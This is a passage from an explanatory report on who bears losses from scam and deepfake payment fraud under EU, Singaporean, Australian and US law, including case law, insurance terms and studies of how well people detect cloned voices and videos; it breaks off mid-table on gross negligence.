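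Article 65 requires the sending bank to suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If the bank sends the payment anyway, the customer bears no loss. If her bank sends the €5,000 even though its system shows that other victims have reported Novak's account, it would probably have to cover her loss. An amount that is unusual for her wouldn't be enough on its own.

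A good voice clone could also defeat this safeguard. If the bank suspends the payment and contacts her, she may insist that she has just spoken to her son, and the bank can then release the money. Article 65 protects customers whose bank failed to suspend a suspicious payment. Her bank did suspend it, so she would probably bear the loss. For an instant transfer, the bank doesn't have to contact her, because it has only ten seconds to decide.

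Article 69 deals with the receiving bank. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the November 2025 announcement of the political agreement, said that this bank would have to freeze any transaction it found suspicious. Under the weaker final text, the bank may return the money if it has objective reasons for suspicion, but must do so only when those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible", which according to the preamble means strong, consistent evidence with no plausible innocent explanation. Lawmakers set the threshold high so that banks wouldn't turn away too many customers who merely look risky.

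Article 83 requires the sending bank to monitor payments for fraud before executing them, and the receiving bank to do so before making the money available. The sending bank must refund a customer if it can't show her that both banks did this for her payment. This gives banks a reason to keep records, but it won't help her if both banks checked the payment and found no sign of fraud.

These three articles are more generous to the customer than Article 59 in one respect. Only her own fraud defeats her claim, so the bank can't avoid paying by showing that she was grossly negligent. The bank concerned, which has the records, must also prove that there was no breach.

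### When a platform has to repay the bank

Articles 59a and 59b impose duties on companies outside the payments industry. Article 59a requires telephone and messaging companies to take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, including faked caller numbers. They and the largest online platforms and search engines must warn users about new scams and set up direct channels for exchanging information with banks. Banks must report fraudulent online content to the company that hosts it.

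Article 59b covers adverts for regulated financial services, such as loans, insurance and investments. The largest platforms and search engines must ask each advertiser for an authorisation number or similar evidence and refuse the advert without it. They must make their best efforts to check the evidence, for instance against public registers, but only through checks that are proportionate and can be automated. The advertiser remains solely responsible for the accuracy of the evidence. A scammer who copies a real investment firm's number might therefore get through.

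Neither article provides for compensation. Parliament's announcement said that platforms would have to repay banks if someone informed them of fraudulent content and they failed to remove it. Article 78(1a) contains this requirement and sets four conditions for it.

- The company is a hosting service, meaning that it stores content supplied by users, and the content is illegal.
- It has lost its protection under Article 6(1) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. A host keeps that protection if it didn't know about the illegal content and, where someone claims damages, wasn't aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. It also keeps it if it acted quickly to remove or block the content once it knew.
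- The content gave rise to an unauthorised payment, or to a payment induced by a scammer posing as the customer's bank within the meaning of Article 59.
- The bank suffered a loss or paid a refund under Article 56, which covers unauthorised payments, or Article 59.

The article doesn't require a formal report. A platform can lose its protection if it was aware of facts from which a diligent business should have recognised the fraud. But it has no general duty to look for such facts.

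Suppose an advert links to a copy of a bank's website. On Sunday a customer enters her login details there, and thieves take €3,000. The bank reports the advert on Monday morning. The platform leaves it up until Thursday, and on Wednesday another customer loses €3,000 in the same way. The bank refunds both customers. If a court decides that the platform removed the advert too slowly, the bank has a good claim against it for the second €3,000. The bank can recover the first €3,000 only if it shows that the platform already had reason to know about the advert.

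Now suppose the advert shows a deepfaked celebrity recommending an investment, and a customer transfers €20,000 herself. Her bank had reported the advert twice, and the platform ignored both reports. The customer authorised the payment and nobody posed as her bank, so she normally has no right to a refund and the platform has nothing to repay. Even if her bank has to cover the loss because it missed warning signs, Article 78(1a) doesn't let it recover the money from the platform, so it would need a separate claim under national law.

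Parliament's announcement therefore makes the platforms' liability sound broader than it is. René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for Parliament, more precisely said that platforms would have to reimburse banks "in certain cases". Telephone companies have no equivalent duty to repay. Within five years of the regulation's entry into force, the European Commission must review how the rules for platforms and telephone companies are working.

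### Singapore's fixed order of payment

Singapore's financial and telecoms regulators introduced the Shared Responsibility Framework in December 2024. It covers only phishing in which a scammer sends a link, the customer enters her login details on a fake website, and the scammer uses them to make payments without her consent.

Banks and e-wallet companies have five main duties under the framework.

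- Block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, the feature in a banking app that approves payments.
- Alert the customer when someone activates a token or carries out a high-risk action.
- Alert her to outgoing payments in real time.
- Provide a way to report fraud at any hour and a "kill switch" that lets her freeze her account.
- Watch for phishing scams that rapidly drain an account.

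Telephone companies must accept text messages with a named sender only from authorised message distributors, block such messages from anyone else, and filter out texts containing known phishing links.

Liability depends first on the bank's conduct. If the bank breached its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company breached its duties, the telephone company bears the whole loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears it. For example, if a text impersonating a delivery company leads to the theft of S$10,000 and the bank failed to send a payment alert, the bank pays the S$10,000, even if the telephone company should have blocked the text.

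Putting the bank first makes claims simpler, because nobody has to divide the loss. Regulators justify the order on the grounds that the bank is the custodian of the customer's money. But the order somewhat weakens the telephone company's incentive to filter. If a missing filter leads to S$100,000 of losses, and the banks also breached their duties in cases that account for S$20,000 of that, the telephone company pays only S$80,000.

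The framework excludes payments that the victim authorised. Its purpose is to maintain confidence in digital banking, and the regulators expected customers to stay responsible for payments they chose to make. The exclusion also fits the duties the framework lists. A 12-hour block on a new token can stop a thief with a stolen password, but it does nothing when a mother uses her own phone to pay someone imitating her son's voice.

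Singapore's framework excludes transfers that victims make themselves, which police found in more than four-fifths of the scam cases reported in 2024. It also excludes some unauthorised payments, such as those that follow a malware attack or a phone call in which the customer reads out a passcode. A victim of voice cloning will therefore rarely benefit from the framework, although other rules or a voluntary payment by the bank may help her.

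Online platforms are not part of the order of payment. Singapore regulates them through the Online Criminal Harms Act. In September 2025, the police used the Act to direct Meta to act against Facebook accounts and adverts that impersonated government office holders. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it didn't comply, but such a fine doesn't compensate victims.

### Australia's duty to take reasonable steps

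Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It covers scams that deceive a person into acting, including by authorising a payment, so it can cover a cloned-voice scam. It generally doesn't cover thefts in which the victim played no part, such as the use of a stolen card number.

The law's six principles require a firm to have policies for dealing with scams, take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt them, report information about them, and respond to consumers who report scams or complain. What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the firm's size, its services and the scam risks its customers face. This standard is more flexible than Singapore's checklist, so a bank that ignores a new kind of deepfake could be in breach even if no rule mentions deepfakes. But customers will find it harder to predict whether they have a claim.

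For the most serious breaches, a court can fine a company the greatest of about A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30% of its turnover during the breach. Victims don't receive this money. They first complain to the firm, then can take the dispute to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free ombudsman service that can award compensation. They can also sue for damages.

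There is no fixed order of payment. Suppose a customer loses A$10,000 after seeing a fake advert, and both her bank and the platform failed to take reasonable steps. The bank might pay A$6,000 and the platform A$4,000. If both took reasonable steps, she recovers nothing. Consumer groups wanted banks to refund victims first, as in Britain, because a victim can't easily find out what went wrong inside several companies.

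The Act has been in force since February 2025, but its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it. The government intends to start with banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms, including social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. In November 2025 the Treasury published draft designations and proposed phasing in the duties from mid-2026, with detailed industry codes to follow. A victim's rights will therefore depend on which duties applied to each firm on the date of the scam.

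| | European Union | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Banks check names, monitor payments and suspend suspicious ones; hosts remove illegal content they know about | Banks delay new tokens, send alerts and watch for drained accounts; telephone companies filter texts | Designated firms take reasonable steps against scams |
| Order of payment | The customer's bank, which may recover from another payment firm or, in limited cases, a host | The bank, then the telephone company, then the customer | No fixed order; firms at fault can share the loss |
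| Main exclusions | Deepfaked relatives, employers and police officers, unless a bank failed a duty | Authorised payments, phishing by phone and malicious software | Thefts in which the victim played no part |
| Burden of proof | Mostly on the bank | Each firm investigates its own conduct; the customer can dispute the result | On the victim in court; the ombudsman can obtain the firms' records |

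The EU column describes the new regulation, which doesn't apply yet.

### The dispute between banks and platforms

Technology companies object that they can't see the payment. A platform may know that an advert looks suspicious, but it doesn't know who paid, how much, or whether the bank ignored a warning. A scam may also begin with an advert, continue in a messaging app run by another company and end with a phone call, so it is hard to say which company caused the loss.

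The industry also argues that the Digital Services Act already settles when a host is liable for illegal content, and that extra liability could push platforms to monitor everything users post or to remove lawful adverts as a precaution. Article 78(1a) largely meets these objections, because it uses the Digital Services Act's own test and the preamble rules out a general duty to monitor.

Under the EU rule, a bank still has good reason to stop a scam payment, because it can't know in advance whether a platform will fail to remove an advert. The objection that banks will take less care if platforms pay would be serious if platforms paid for every scam that began online.

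Banks reply that platforms earn money from the adverts and can see things that banks can't, such as the advertiser's identity and the other adverts it has bought. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even if the true figure is much smaller, Meta loses revenue when it removes fraudulent adverts, which is a reason not to rely on its commercial interests alone to get them removed.

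The banks' other main evidence is about where scams begin. UK Finance's figure that 66% of APP cases start online comes from its member banks. Revolut, a payment firm that wants platforms to reimburse victims, said Meta's services accounted for 62% of the fraud its customers reported in the first half of 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator has no such commercial interest, but it also used banks' data to trace 54% of British APP cases in 2023, and 18% of the losses, to Meta's services.

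All these figures depend on what victims told their banks, and a victim may name the app where she first met the scammer even if the lie that persuaded her to pay came later by phone. The figures are still good evidence that a large share of scams begins on social media, but weaker evidence that platforms should bear the same share of the losses, because online cases often involve small sums and a platform may not have been able to recognise the scam.

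EU platforms also won't have to pay for most of the kinds of scam behind these percentages, because most UK cases are purchase scams. Under the EU regulation, a buyer whose goods never arrive has authorised the payment and nobody has posed as her bank, so Article 78(1a) wouldn't apply even if the platform had ignored repeated reports about the seller. Australia's framework could cover that case once its duties apply to the platform, because the buyer can claim directly from the platform without first getting a refund from her bank.

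Regulators can also pressure platforms without making them compensate anyone. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reported on 3 December that the European Commission had accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. If the accusation leads Meta to remove more of these adverts, it could prevent investment and purchase scams for which the new regulation gives banks no claim against the company.

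## When a company is deceived into paying

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but went on to send HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. He made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The scammers also deceived him through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press (2024)).

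Arup seems to have borne the loss. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reports that the fraud cost the firm £25 million in its 2024 accounts, and that the 2025 accounts called the incident resolved and recorded no exceptional item for it. The stolen HK$200 million was worth about £20 million at the time, so the £25 million may include related costs. No recovery or insurance payment has become public. Arup said in its annual report that the attack had not affected its financial stability, which is believable, since £25 million is about 1% of its yearly turnover.

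Some companies recover more of their money. International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that the Italian private bank Fideuram sent $108 million after a similar deception and had still not recovered about €36 million.

In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men over an alleged $129 million fraud of this kind. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an email from the indictment that appeared to come from the chief executive of a New York investment bank. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The agreement gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues whether the deal was real. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports losses that include nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system and about $11.5 million from a British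 technology company. The men have not been convicted, and one man's lawyers deny the charges.

### How Article 4A divides the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is the main law when an American company tries to recover such a payment from its bank. It covers wires and most other transfers that companies order. (The parties in New York v. Citibank dispute whether it also covers wires that consumers order online.) A court decides the company's claim in up to four steps.

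1. It decides whether the company authorised the payment order. An order counts as authorised if someone with power to act for the company gave it. If so, the company bears the loss and the analysis stops.
2. If nobody with that power gave the order, the court looks for a security procedure that the bank and the company had agreed on, such as a code or a call back to a known number. Comparing signatures isn't enough by itself.
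3. The company still bears the loss if the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank proves that it followed it in good faith, along with any written limits the company had set.
4. The company can move the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief was not one of its trusted people and did not get in through its staff, its systems or a source it controlled.

If the bank fails at step 2 or 3, it has to refund the money.

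A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. Under the statute, as printed in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), the judge considers the company's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a company turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by one it prefers, the law treats that one as reasonable too.

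The drafters assumed that good security procedures are the best way to prevent fraudulent orders. They explain in their official comments, which the South Carolina Legislature publishes with the statute, that a bank without a reasonable procedure accepts orders at its own risk. A bank that has one and follows it can pass the risk to the customer. This gives banks a reason to offer good security, but only against people who pretend to be the customer.

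Suppose a thief wants $1 million from a manufacturer. The result depends on whom he deceives.

| What the thief does | Authorised? | Who bears the $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Clones the treasurer's voice and phones the bank, which skips the agreed call-back | No | The bank |
| Steals the treasurer's login and codes, and the bank follows a reasonable procedure | No | The company |
| Gets the codes from a dishonest bank employee, and the company can prove it | No | The bank |
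| Clones the chief executive's voice and phones the treasurer, who sends the wire | Yes | The company |

In the last case the bank's security makes no difference. It could have had the best procedure in the country or none at all.

### Deceived employees have real authority

*Niram* shows how strict this is. In 2021 a fraudster got into the email account of the president of Niram, a New Jersey building contractor, and told the company's controller to wire money to Singapore and Hong Kong. Sixteen wires totaling $8.57 million went through in about five weeks.

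Niram had a good argument that its security had failed. Its agreement with Sterling National Bank required one employee to start each wire and another to approve it. The controller started all the wires, and then she or a colleague approved them with a former employee's login. The set-up form also limited each wire to $500,000, but the bank had wrongly entered the limit as $750,000. Ten of the wires were over $500,000.

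In *Niram, Inc. v. Sterling National Bank*, Judge Vyskocil (2023) still ruled for the bank. The controller had actual authority to send wires, and a stranger's deception didn't remove it. The contract described the $500,000 limit as protection for the bank, so Niram couldn't rely on it. Niram had also used the former employee's login for a genuine payment that spring and never objected. Because the wires were authorised, the judge didn't consider whether the security was adequate. She dismissed the claims for gross negligence and breach of contract because Article 4A displaces them.

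A bank's check with the company doesn't help if the bank asks the person who was deceived. In *Harborview v. Cross River Bank*, a hacker used a chief executive's email account to order wire transfers to Hong Kong. The bank phoned to confirm each transfer, but it called the employee who had sent them, and she believed they were genuine. The court dismissed the first version of the claim in 2022 on the same reasoning as in *Niram* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022)).

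Harborview then argued more narrowly that the employee had authority to send wires only within the United States. In *Harborview Capital Partners, LLC v. Cross River Bank* (October 2023), Judge McNulty let the company look for more evidence. He thought that forms saying the company did no foreign business were not enough, but that a specific instruction limiting her authority might be. A company that never pays abroad can therefore improve its position by telling its bank in writing that no employee may order a foreign wire.

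A company can have a better claim against its bank when an employee steals from it than when an honest employee makes a mistake. The lens maker Essilor sued JPMorgan Chase after an employee allegedly used a colleague's login to approve his own fraudulent wires, and another New York judge let the claim go ahead.

Companies can also bear the loss when a payment was plainly unauthorised. In May 2025 an impostor posing as a fraud officer from Fifth Third Bank obtained login details from Hegira Health. Someone then changed the account settings to let one person approve a wire instead of two, and the bank sent 14 wires, for about $2.09 million, to recipients who shared one Miami address. Hegira argued that the bank's fraud-scoring system should have caught this. A federal judge in Michigan dismissed the case in July 2026 because the two sides had never agreed to use that system as a security procedure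 (ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026)). Under this ruling, a bank can avoid liability under Article 4A even if it fails to use good fraud detection it already has, unless the contract mentions that system.

### The credit union that didn't read its warnings

The company can also sue the bank that received the money. Section 4A-207 covers payment orders in which the name and the account number belong to different people, and *Studco* is now a leading case on it.

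Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018 Studco received an email, supposedly from Olympic, giving a new account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 to the account, all naming "Olympic Steel Inc" as the recipient. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a fake job advert and apparently believed she was handling money for a property business.

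The credit union's software detected the mismatch every time and stored a warning that the payee's name did not contain "Taylor". Nobody read the warnings. The system produced hundreds or thousands a day, some for only a missing initial, and it didn't alert anyone.

The trial judge ordered the credit union to repay everything because it had no reasonable routine for acting on its own system's warnings. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2025. Judge Niemeyer (2025), in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, explained that a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the account belongs to someone other than the named recipient. The bank has no duty to check for a mismatch, and a warning that no person has seen doesn't count as knowledge, even if more care would have revealed the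 problem. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision that October (ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025)).

The law firm Katten titled its note on the case "The more you know can hurt you". A bank that never opens the reports has no liability under this section. If a bank pays a clerk to read them and the clerk sees a mismatch but lets the deposit through, the bank may be liable for the whole payment. A bank that read every warning and stopped every bad payment would also owe nothing, but it would have had to pay for the review.

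The court accepted this because checking mismatches would burden everyone else. The American system for these payments handles more than 33 billion transfers a year, and most mismatches are harmless. Reviewing 1,000 warnings a day at two minutes each would take a credit union about 33 hours of work a day. The judge also thought Studco was better placed to prevent the loss. The email came from an address ending in "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com", and Studco never asked why an Ohio steel company would bank with a local credit union in Virginia.

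These are good reasons not to make people read every warning, but they apply less to software, which can tell a missing initial from a completely different name. Name checks in Britain and the euro area already run automatically. But American judges can't require such a check when the statute expressly says the bank need not make one, so the requirement would have to come from legislators or from the payment system's own rules.

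The incentive not to check for mismatches also has limits, because banks have duties under other laws. Judge Wynn, who agreed with the result in *Studco* but not with all the reasoning, pointed out that Taylor's attempts to wire money overseas had set off a sanctions alert in late October. The credit union's compliance manager began investigating. Two more payments, worth over $150,000, arrived in November, and Judge Wynn thought a court could infer that someone at the credit union knew of the mismatch by then.

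He would still have ruled against Studco, because he read Article 4A as letting a company claim only against its own bank. Studco would have to recover from JPMorgan Chase, which would then recover from the credit union. Most courts that have considered the question agree.

### The supplier still wants its money

Studco also had to pay Olympic for the steel, because a buyer that pays a thief normally still owes the supplier.

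This can seem unfair when the thief got in through the supplier's email. Some American courts therefore ask which side was better placed to prevent the fraud, borrowing from an older rule about cheques made out to impostors. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another dealer and sent about $736,000 to a hacker who had taken over the seller's email account. The trial judge made the buyer pay again. The Sixth Circuit appeals court sent the case back to determine whether each dealer had taken ordinary care. If both had been careless, they could share the loss.

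Suppose a buyer sent a thief the $100,000 it owed a supplier. The supplier knew that someone had broken into its email but didn't warn its customers, and the buyer changed the account number without phoning anyone to check. If a court puts 60% of the blame on the buyer, the buyer pays the supplier another $60,000 and the supplier loses the remaining $40,000.

The buyer will often fare worse in such a comparison, because it can stop most of these frauds by taking a few minutes to call a number it already has on file. In 2025 a California court held that defendants who had wired money to a fraudster still owed the plaintiff $475,000. The law firm Proskauer (2025) argued from the case that companies should use several layers of checks, since voice cloning can now defeat some of the old ones. A supplier that keeps quiet about a break-in is in a weaker position, because the buyer cannot discover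 it.

Deciding fault this way can mean paying experts to work out whose email the thief hacked. Trading partners can avoid much of that expense by agreeing in their contract, for example, that new bank details take effect only after a call to a named person.

### What insurance pays for

A company that can't recover the money from a bank or a supplier may be able to claim on its crime or cyber insurance. These policies also often treat authorised and unauthorised payments differently, with a high limit for thefts in which a criminal makes the transfer and a much lower one for "social engineering", in which someone tricks an employee into making it.

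Mississippi Silicon, a metals producer, sent just over $1 million to an account it wrongly believed belonged to one of its suppliers. Its insurance policy covered up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the lower limit applied, because the computer-fraud clause required a transfer made without the company's knowledge or consent, and its employees had known about the transfers and approved them.

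Many insurers also require a call-back, in which the employee confirms new payment details by phoning a number the company already had. Suppose a company has $5 million of crime cover with a $250,000 limit for deception, and an employee sends $1 million after a deepfaked video call. If she first phoned the finance chief on his usual number and a thief had diverted the call, the insurer pays $250,000 and the company bears the other $750,000. If she relied on the video call alone, she hasn't met the condition and the company may get nothing. The condition gives companies a reason to adopt a cheap precaution, but it removes cover in many cases where a deepfake worked.

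Insurers have begun to mention deepfakes by name. In 2024 the American cyber insurer Coalition extended its cover for fraudulent transfers to explicitly include deepfaked instructions. This removes an argument about whether a cloned voice counts as a fraudulent instruction, though it doesn't necessarily raise the coverage limit. In December 2025 Coalition added a clause that pays for help when a deepfake damages a company's reputation, such as forensic analysis and getting the material taken down, but this wouldn't have reimbursed the HK$200 million that Arup lost.

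Companies that handle other people's money face another problem. RealPage, which processed rent payments for property managers, lost millions of dollars of its clients' money after a thief deceived an employee. It reimbursed the clients, but a court held that its crime policy didn't cover the money because RealPage had neither owned nor held it. An article on the case in The Brief (2025), a journal for insurance lawyers, recommends working out beforehand who would be legally responsible for the funds and whose insurance would respond. A payroll firm or a law firm could easily have the same gap in its cover. (Insurance for mistakes by AI agents raises separate questions.)

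### Why consumer rules leave companies out

Regulation E protects only consumers, and the EU's new refund for bank impersonation will too. The official comment on Article 4A describes consumer payments as "essentially different" from the large wires that Article 4A was mainly written for. The rules treat companies differently on the assumption that they can require two approvals for a payment, negotiate with their bank, buy insurance and survive a loss.

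That is mostly true of Arup, because it could have required a second person to phone London. A guaranteed refund of HK$200 million would also tempt dishonest employees to collude with outsiders.

An article in the National Law Review describes the opposing theory, that financial institutions should do the most to stop deepfake fraud because they handle the transactions and can verify identities. That reasoning applies better to the banks that received Arup's money than to the one that sent it, because five accounts took in an average of HK$40 million each within a week, and the banks holding them had a chance to question the transfers.

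The case for leaving companies out is much weaker for small ones. A bakery with four employees can't easily have one person start a payment and another approve it. Article 4A lets a bank agree to bear more of the risk, but a bakery is unlikely to get a large bank to change its standard contract. The test of commercial reasonableness may even work against the bakery, since the official comments accept that the most secure procedures can be too expensive for a customer that makes few or small payments. Arup lost about 1% of a year's turnover, but a $50,000 loss could close the bakery.

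American courts have made little allowance for this. A New York orchard that lost money to unauthorised transfers sued both its own bank and the receiving bank, and a federal judge dismissed the whole case (Spotts, in *Bad Apples*). In *Cadence Bank v. Elizondo*, a scammer posing as a client persuaded a Texas lawyer to wire out money from a fake settlement. The Texas Supreme Court sided with the bank, holding that the deposit agreement and the commercial code governed and that the bank's wire request form didn't change them (JD Supra). Another court has said that Article 4A was designed for "sophisticated parties", but the orchard and the lawyer were not much like that.

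Britain's reimbursement rules instead treat businesses as consumers if they have fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Larger firms have no right to a refund under these rules. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to persuade an eligible bakery to send £50,000 to a mule account at another British bank, the bakery can normally recover at least £49,900.

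## What deepfakes change about the care a victim can be asked to take

Most rules that return money to scam victims require the victim to take some care. British and European banks can refuse to refund a grossly negligent customer, and many insurers won't pay a company whose employee skipped a call-back. Even under Regulation E, where most carelessness doesn't count against a customer, she bears more of the loss if she reports it late. An obvious precaution used to be checking that the caller sounded like the person he claimed to be. Recent experiments suggest that this check is now too unreliable for a bank to blame a customer who gets it wrong. Other precautions work even against a perfect copy of a voice, so the law can still require them.

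### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Researchers have tested whether listeners can match a voice to a person, and whether they can tell AI speech from human speech. The mother in Leeds relies mainly on matching the voice, because she is wondering whether the caller is her son and may never consider that the voice could be AI-generated.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In the first test, 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices were AI-generated, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that paired a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices. In the second test,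 another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%.

Clones passed as real less often in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), where 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses, but they also matched two real recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time. In both studies, a clone passed about 85% as often as a genuine recording. Some of the doubts about clones therefore reflect how hard it is to match any unfamiliar voice.

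A mother knows her son's voice much better than these listeners knew the speakers. In 78% of the *VIPBench* trials, the listener couldn't identify the public figure. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice in depth. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people recognised the clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. A mother might still do better, because few people know a professor's voice as well as their own child's.

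*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test of whether people can tell AI speech from human speech, an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which scammers can easily use. The game played the harder fakes more often, which lowers these scores somewhat. Players correctly identified only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021. People seem to have become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at catching fake ones.

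Players who got immediate feedback improved slightly with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't make them better at telling deepfake voices from real ones. A bank therefore couldn't reasonably expect a customer to have learned how to spot clones from its awareness campaign.

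Only one of these experiments used scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips of fake bank, tax and prize calls to 22 people and asked them to classify each voice as human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clips used only two human and two AI voices, so the low score may reflect those particular voices more than scam calls in general. The AI voices were also generic rather than clones of particular people.

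### How well people recognise a fake video

Results for video vary even more, because they depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to about 118 student volunteers. The students correctly identified about 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fakes, which came from seven recent video generators. They called 25.2% of one generator's videos fake, almost the same as the 24.0% of real videos they mistook for fakes.

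Other studies report better scores. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people caught 282 of 390 deepfakes, or 72%, but they were just as confident judging deepfakes as real videos. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) used a task closer to Arup's video call, asking 24 people whether the speaker was the person named. They correctly judged 73% of the fakes overall, but only 46% in one selected set. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people beat chance with both faces and voices. But people often fail at this check even when they concentrate on it, so it is a poor basis for deciding who loses £5,000.

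### Why an urgent call is different

In most of these experiments, people know that some clips are fake, can give the task their full attention and lose nothing if they are wrong. The mother isn't expecting a fake, and she hears a frightened voice that gives her a reason to act before she thinks. The phone line can also remove detail that might reveal a clone. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls even after saying they were suspicious.

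Ordinary distraction may have little effect on how well people detect cloned voices. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to newsreaders and their voice clones, and the task generally didn't make them less accurate at telling the two apart. But a memory task is a poor test of how well people would judge a voice when they believe their son is in trouble.

Unlike a listener in an experiment who hears only a recording, the mother can ask the caller something only her son would know. But the scammer can avoid answering by crying, blaming a bad line or passing the phone to someone posing as a police officer.

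These differences make it hard to estimate how many mothers would notice a cloned voice, but the experiments still help to judge carelessness. If the typical attentive listener accepts about five clones in six, accepting one is an ordinary mistake rather than gross negligence.

### Precautions that work against a perfect copy

Asking customers to be more suspicious would also have a cost, because most urgent calls from relatives are genuine. Suppose 1,000 parents get a call from a son who needs £5,000, and one of the callers is a clone. If the parents judged by ear as accurately as Müller and Choong's players judged real voices and commercial clones, they would turn away about 359 real sons, and the clone would still have a 39% chance of succeeding. (Half the clips in the game were fake, so real parents would probably turn away fewer sons and miss more clones.)

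Now suppose every parent rings their son back on his usual number, which takes £1 worth of time. The calls cost £1,000 in total and could prevent a £5,000 loss, so they are worthwhile if ringing back exposes the clone more than one time in five. It should usually do much better than that, because however good the clone is, the real son can answer and say he is fine.

Calling back fails if the son doesn't answer or if the scammer has taken over his number. The scammer can also say in advance that the phone broke in the crash. And the call has to reach the person being imitated. In the Harborview case, it reached the person the scammer had deceived.

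A delay gives the victim time to discover the fraud. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will let customers set limits on their transfers, and if a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase will take effect only after four hours unless she has changed that setting. According to the Council of the European Union's text, a scammer could otherwise persuade a victim to raise her limit and take the money at once. If the woman has a limit of €1,000 and the caller wants €5,000, her son may happen to ring during those four hours and she could learn that the earlier call was fake. The delay doesn't help if her limit was already €5,000, and it does little against an investment scam that she has believed for months.

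A second approver can help a company if that person checks the request independently, but adds little if both employees join the same deepfaked video call. Similarly, a household could agree that a parent will speak to another relative before sending a large sum.

The payee-name check also works no matter how convincing the voice is, but only if the account name looks wrong to the customer. Under the EU text, a bank must tell her what could happen if she ignores a mismatch, but it can't refuse a payment because of a mismatch alone. So she can still make the payment if she believes the caller.

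The evidence that warnings and holds work is weaker than the argument for using them. The British firm's losses came in below forecast after it introduced payment holds, but it introduced other controls at the same time, so its results don't show how much the holds achieved. Warnings may not stop a victim who believes the story, and research that Bhatti and colleagues cite suggests that even a suspicious victim may go ahead with the payment.

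A warning that reads "Could this be a scam?" leaves the mother to judge the voice again. It would probably be more useful to tell her to hang up and ring her son on the number saved in her phone, and to hold the payment until she has had time to call. That instruction would also make it easier to decide later whether she was careless.

### How recital 82 judges gross negligence

Recital 82 of the EU regulation, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, describes gross negligence as "conduct exhibiting a significant degree of carelessness". Its example is a customer who keeps the credentials for authorising a payment beside her card, where anyone can read them. The recital then lists circumstances to take into account.

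Suppose a scammer clones the voice of a customer's bank adviser, makes the bank's number appear on the customer's phone and persuades her to send €8,000 to a "safe account". The customer is entitled to a refund under Article 59 unless the bank proves that she was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

| What recital 82 says to consider | How it could affect her claim |
|---|---|
| How innovative and complex the fraud was | A convincing clone combined with a faked number helps her |
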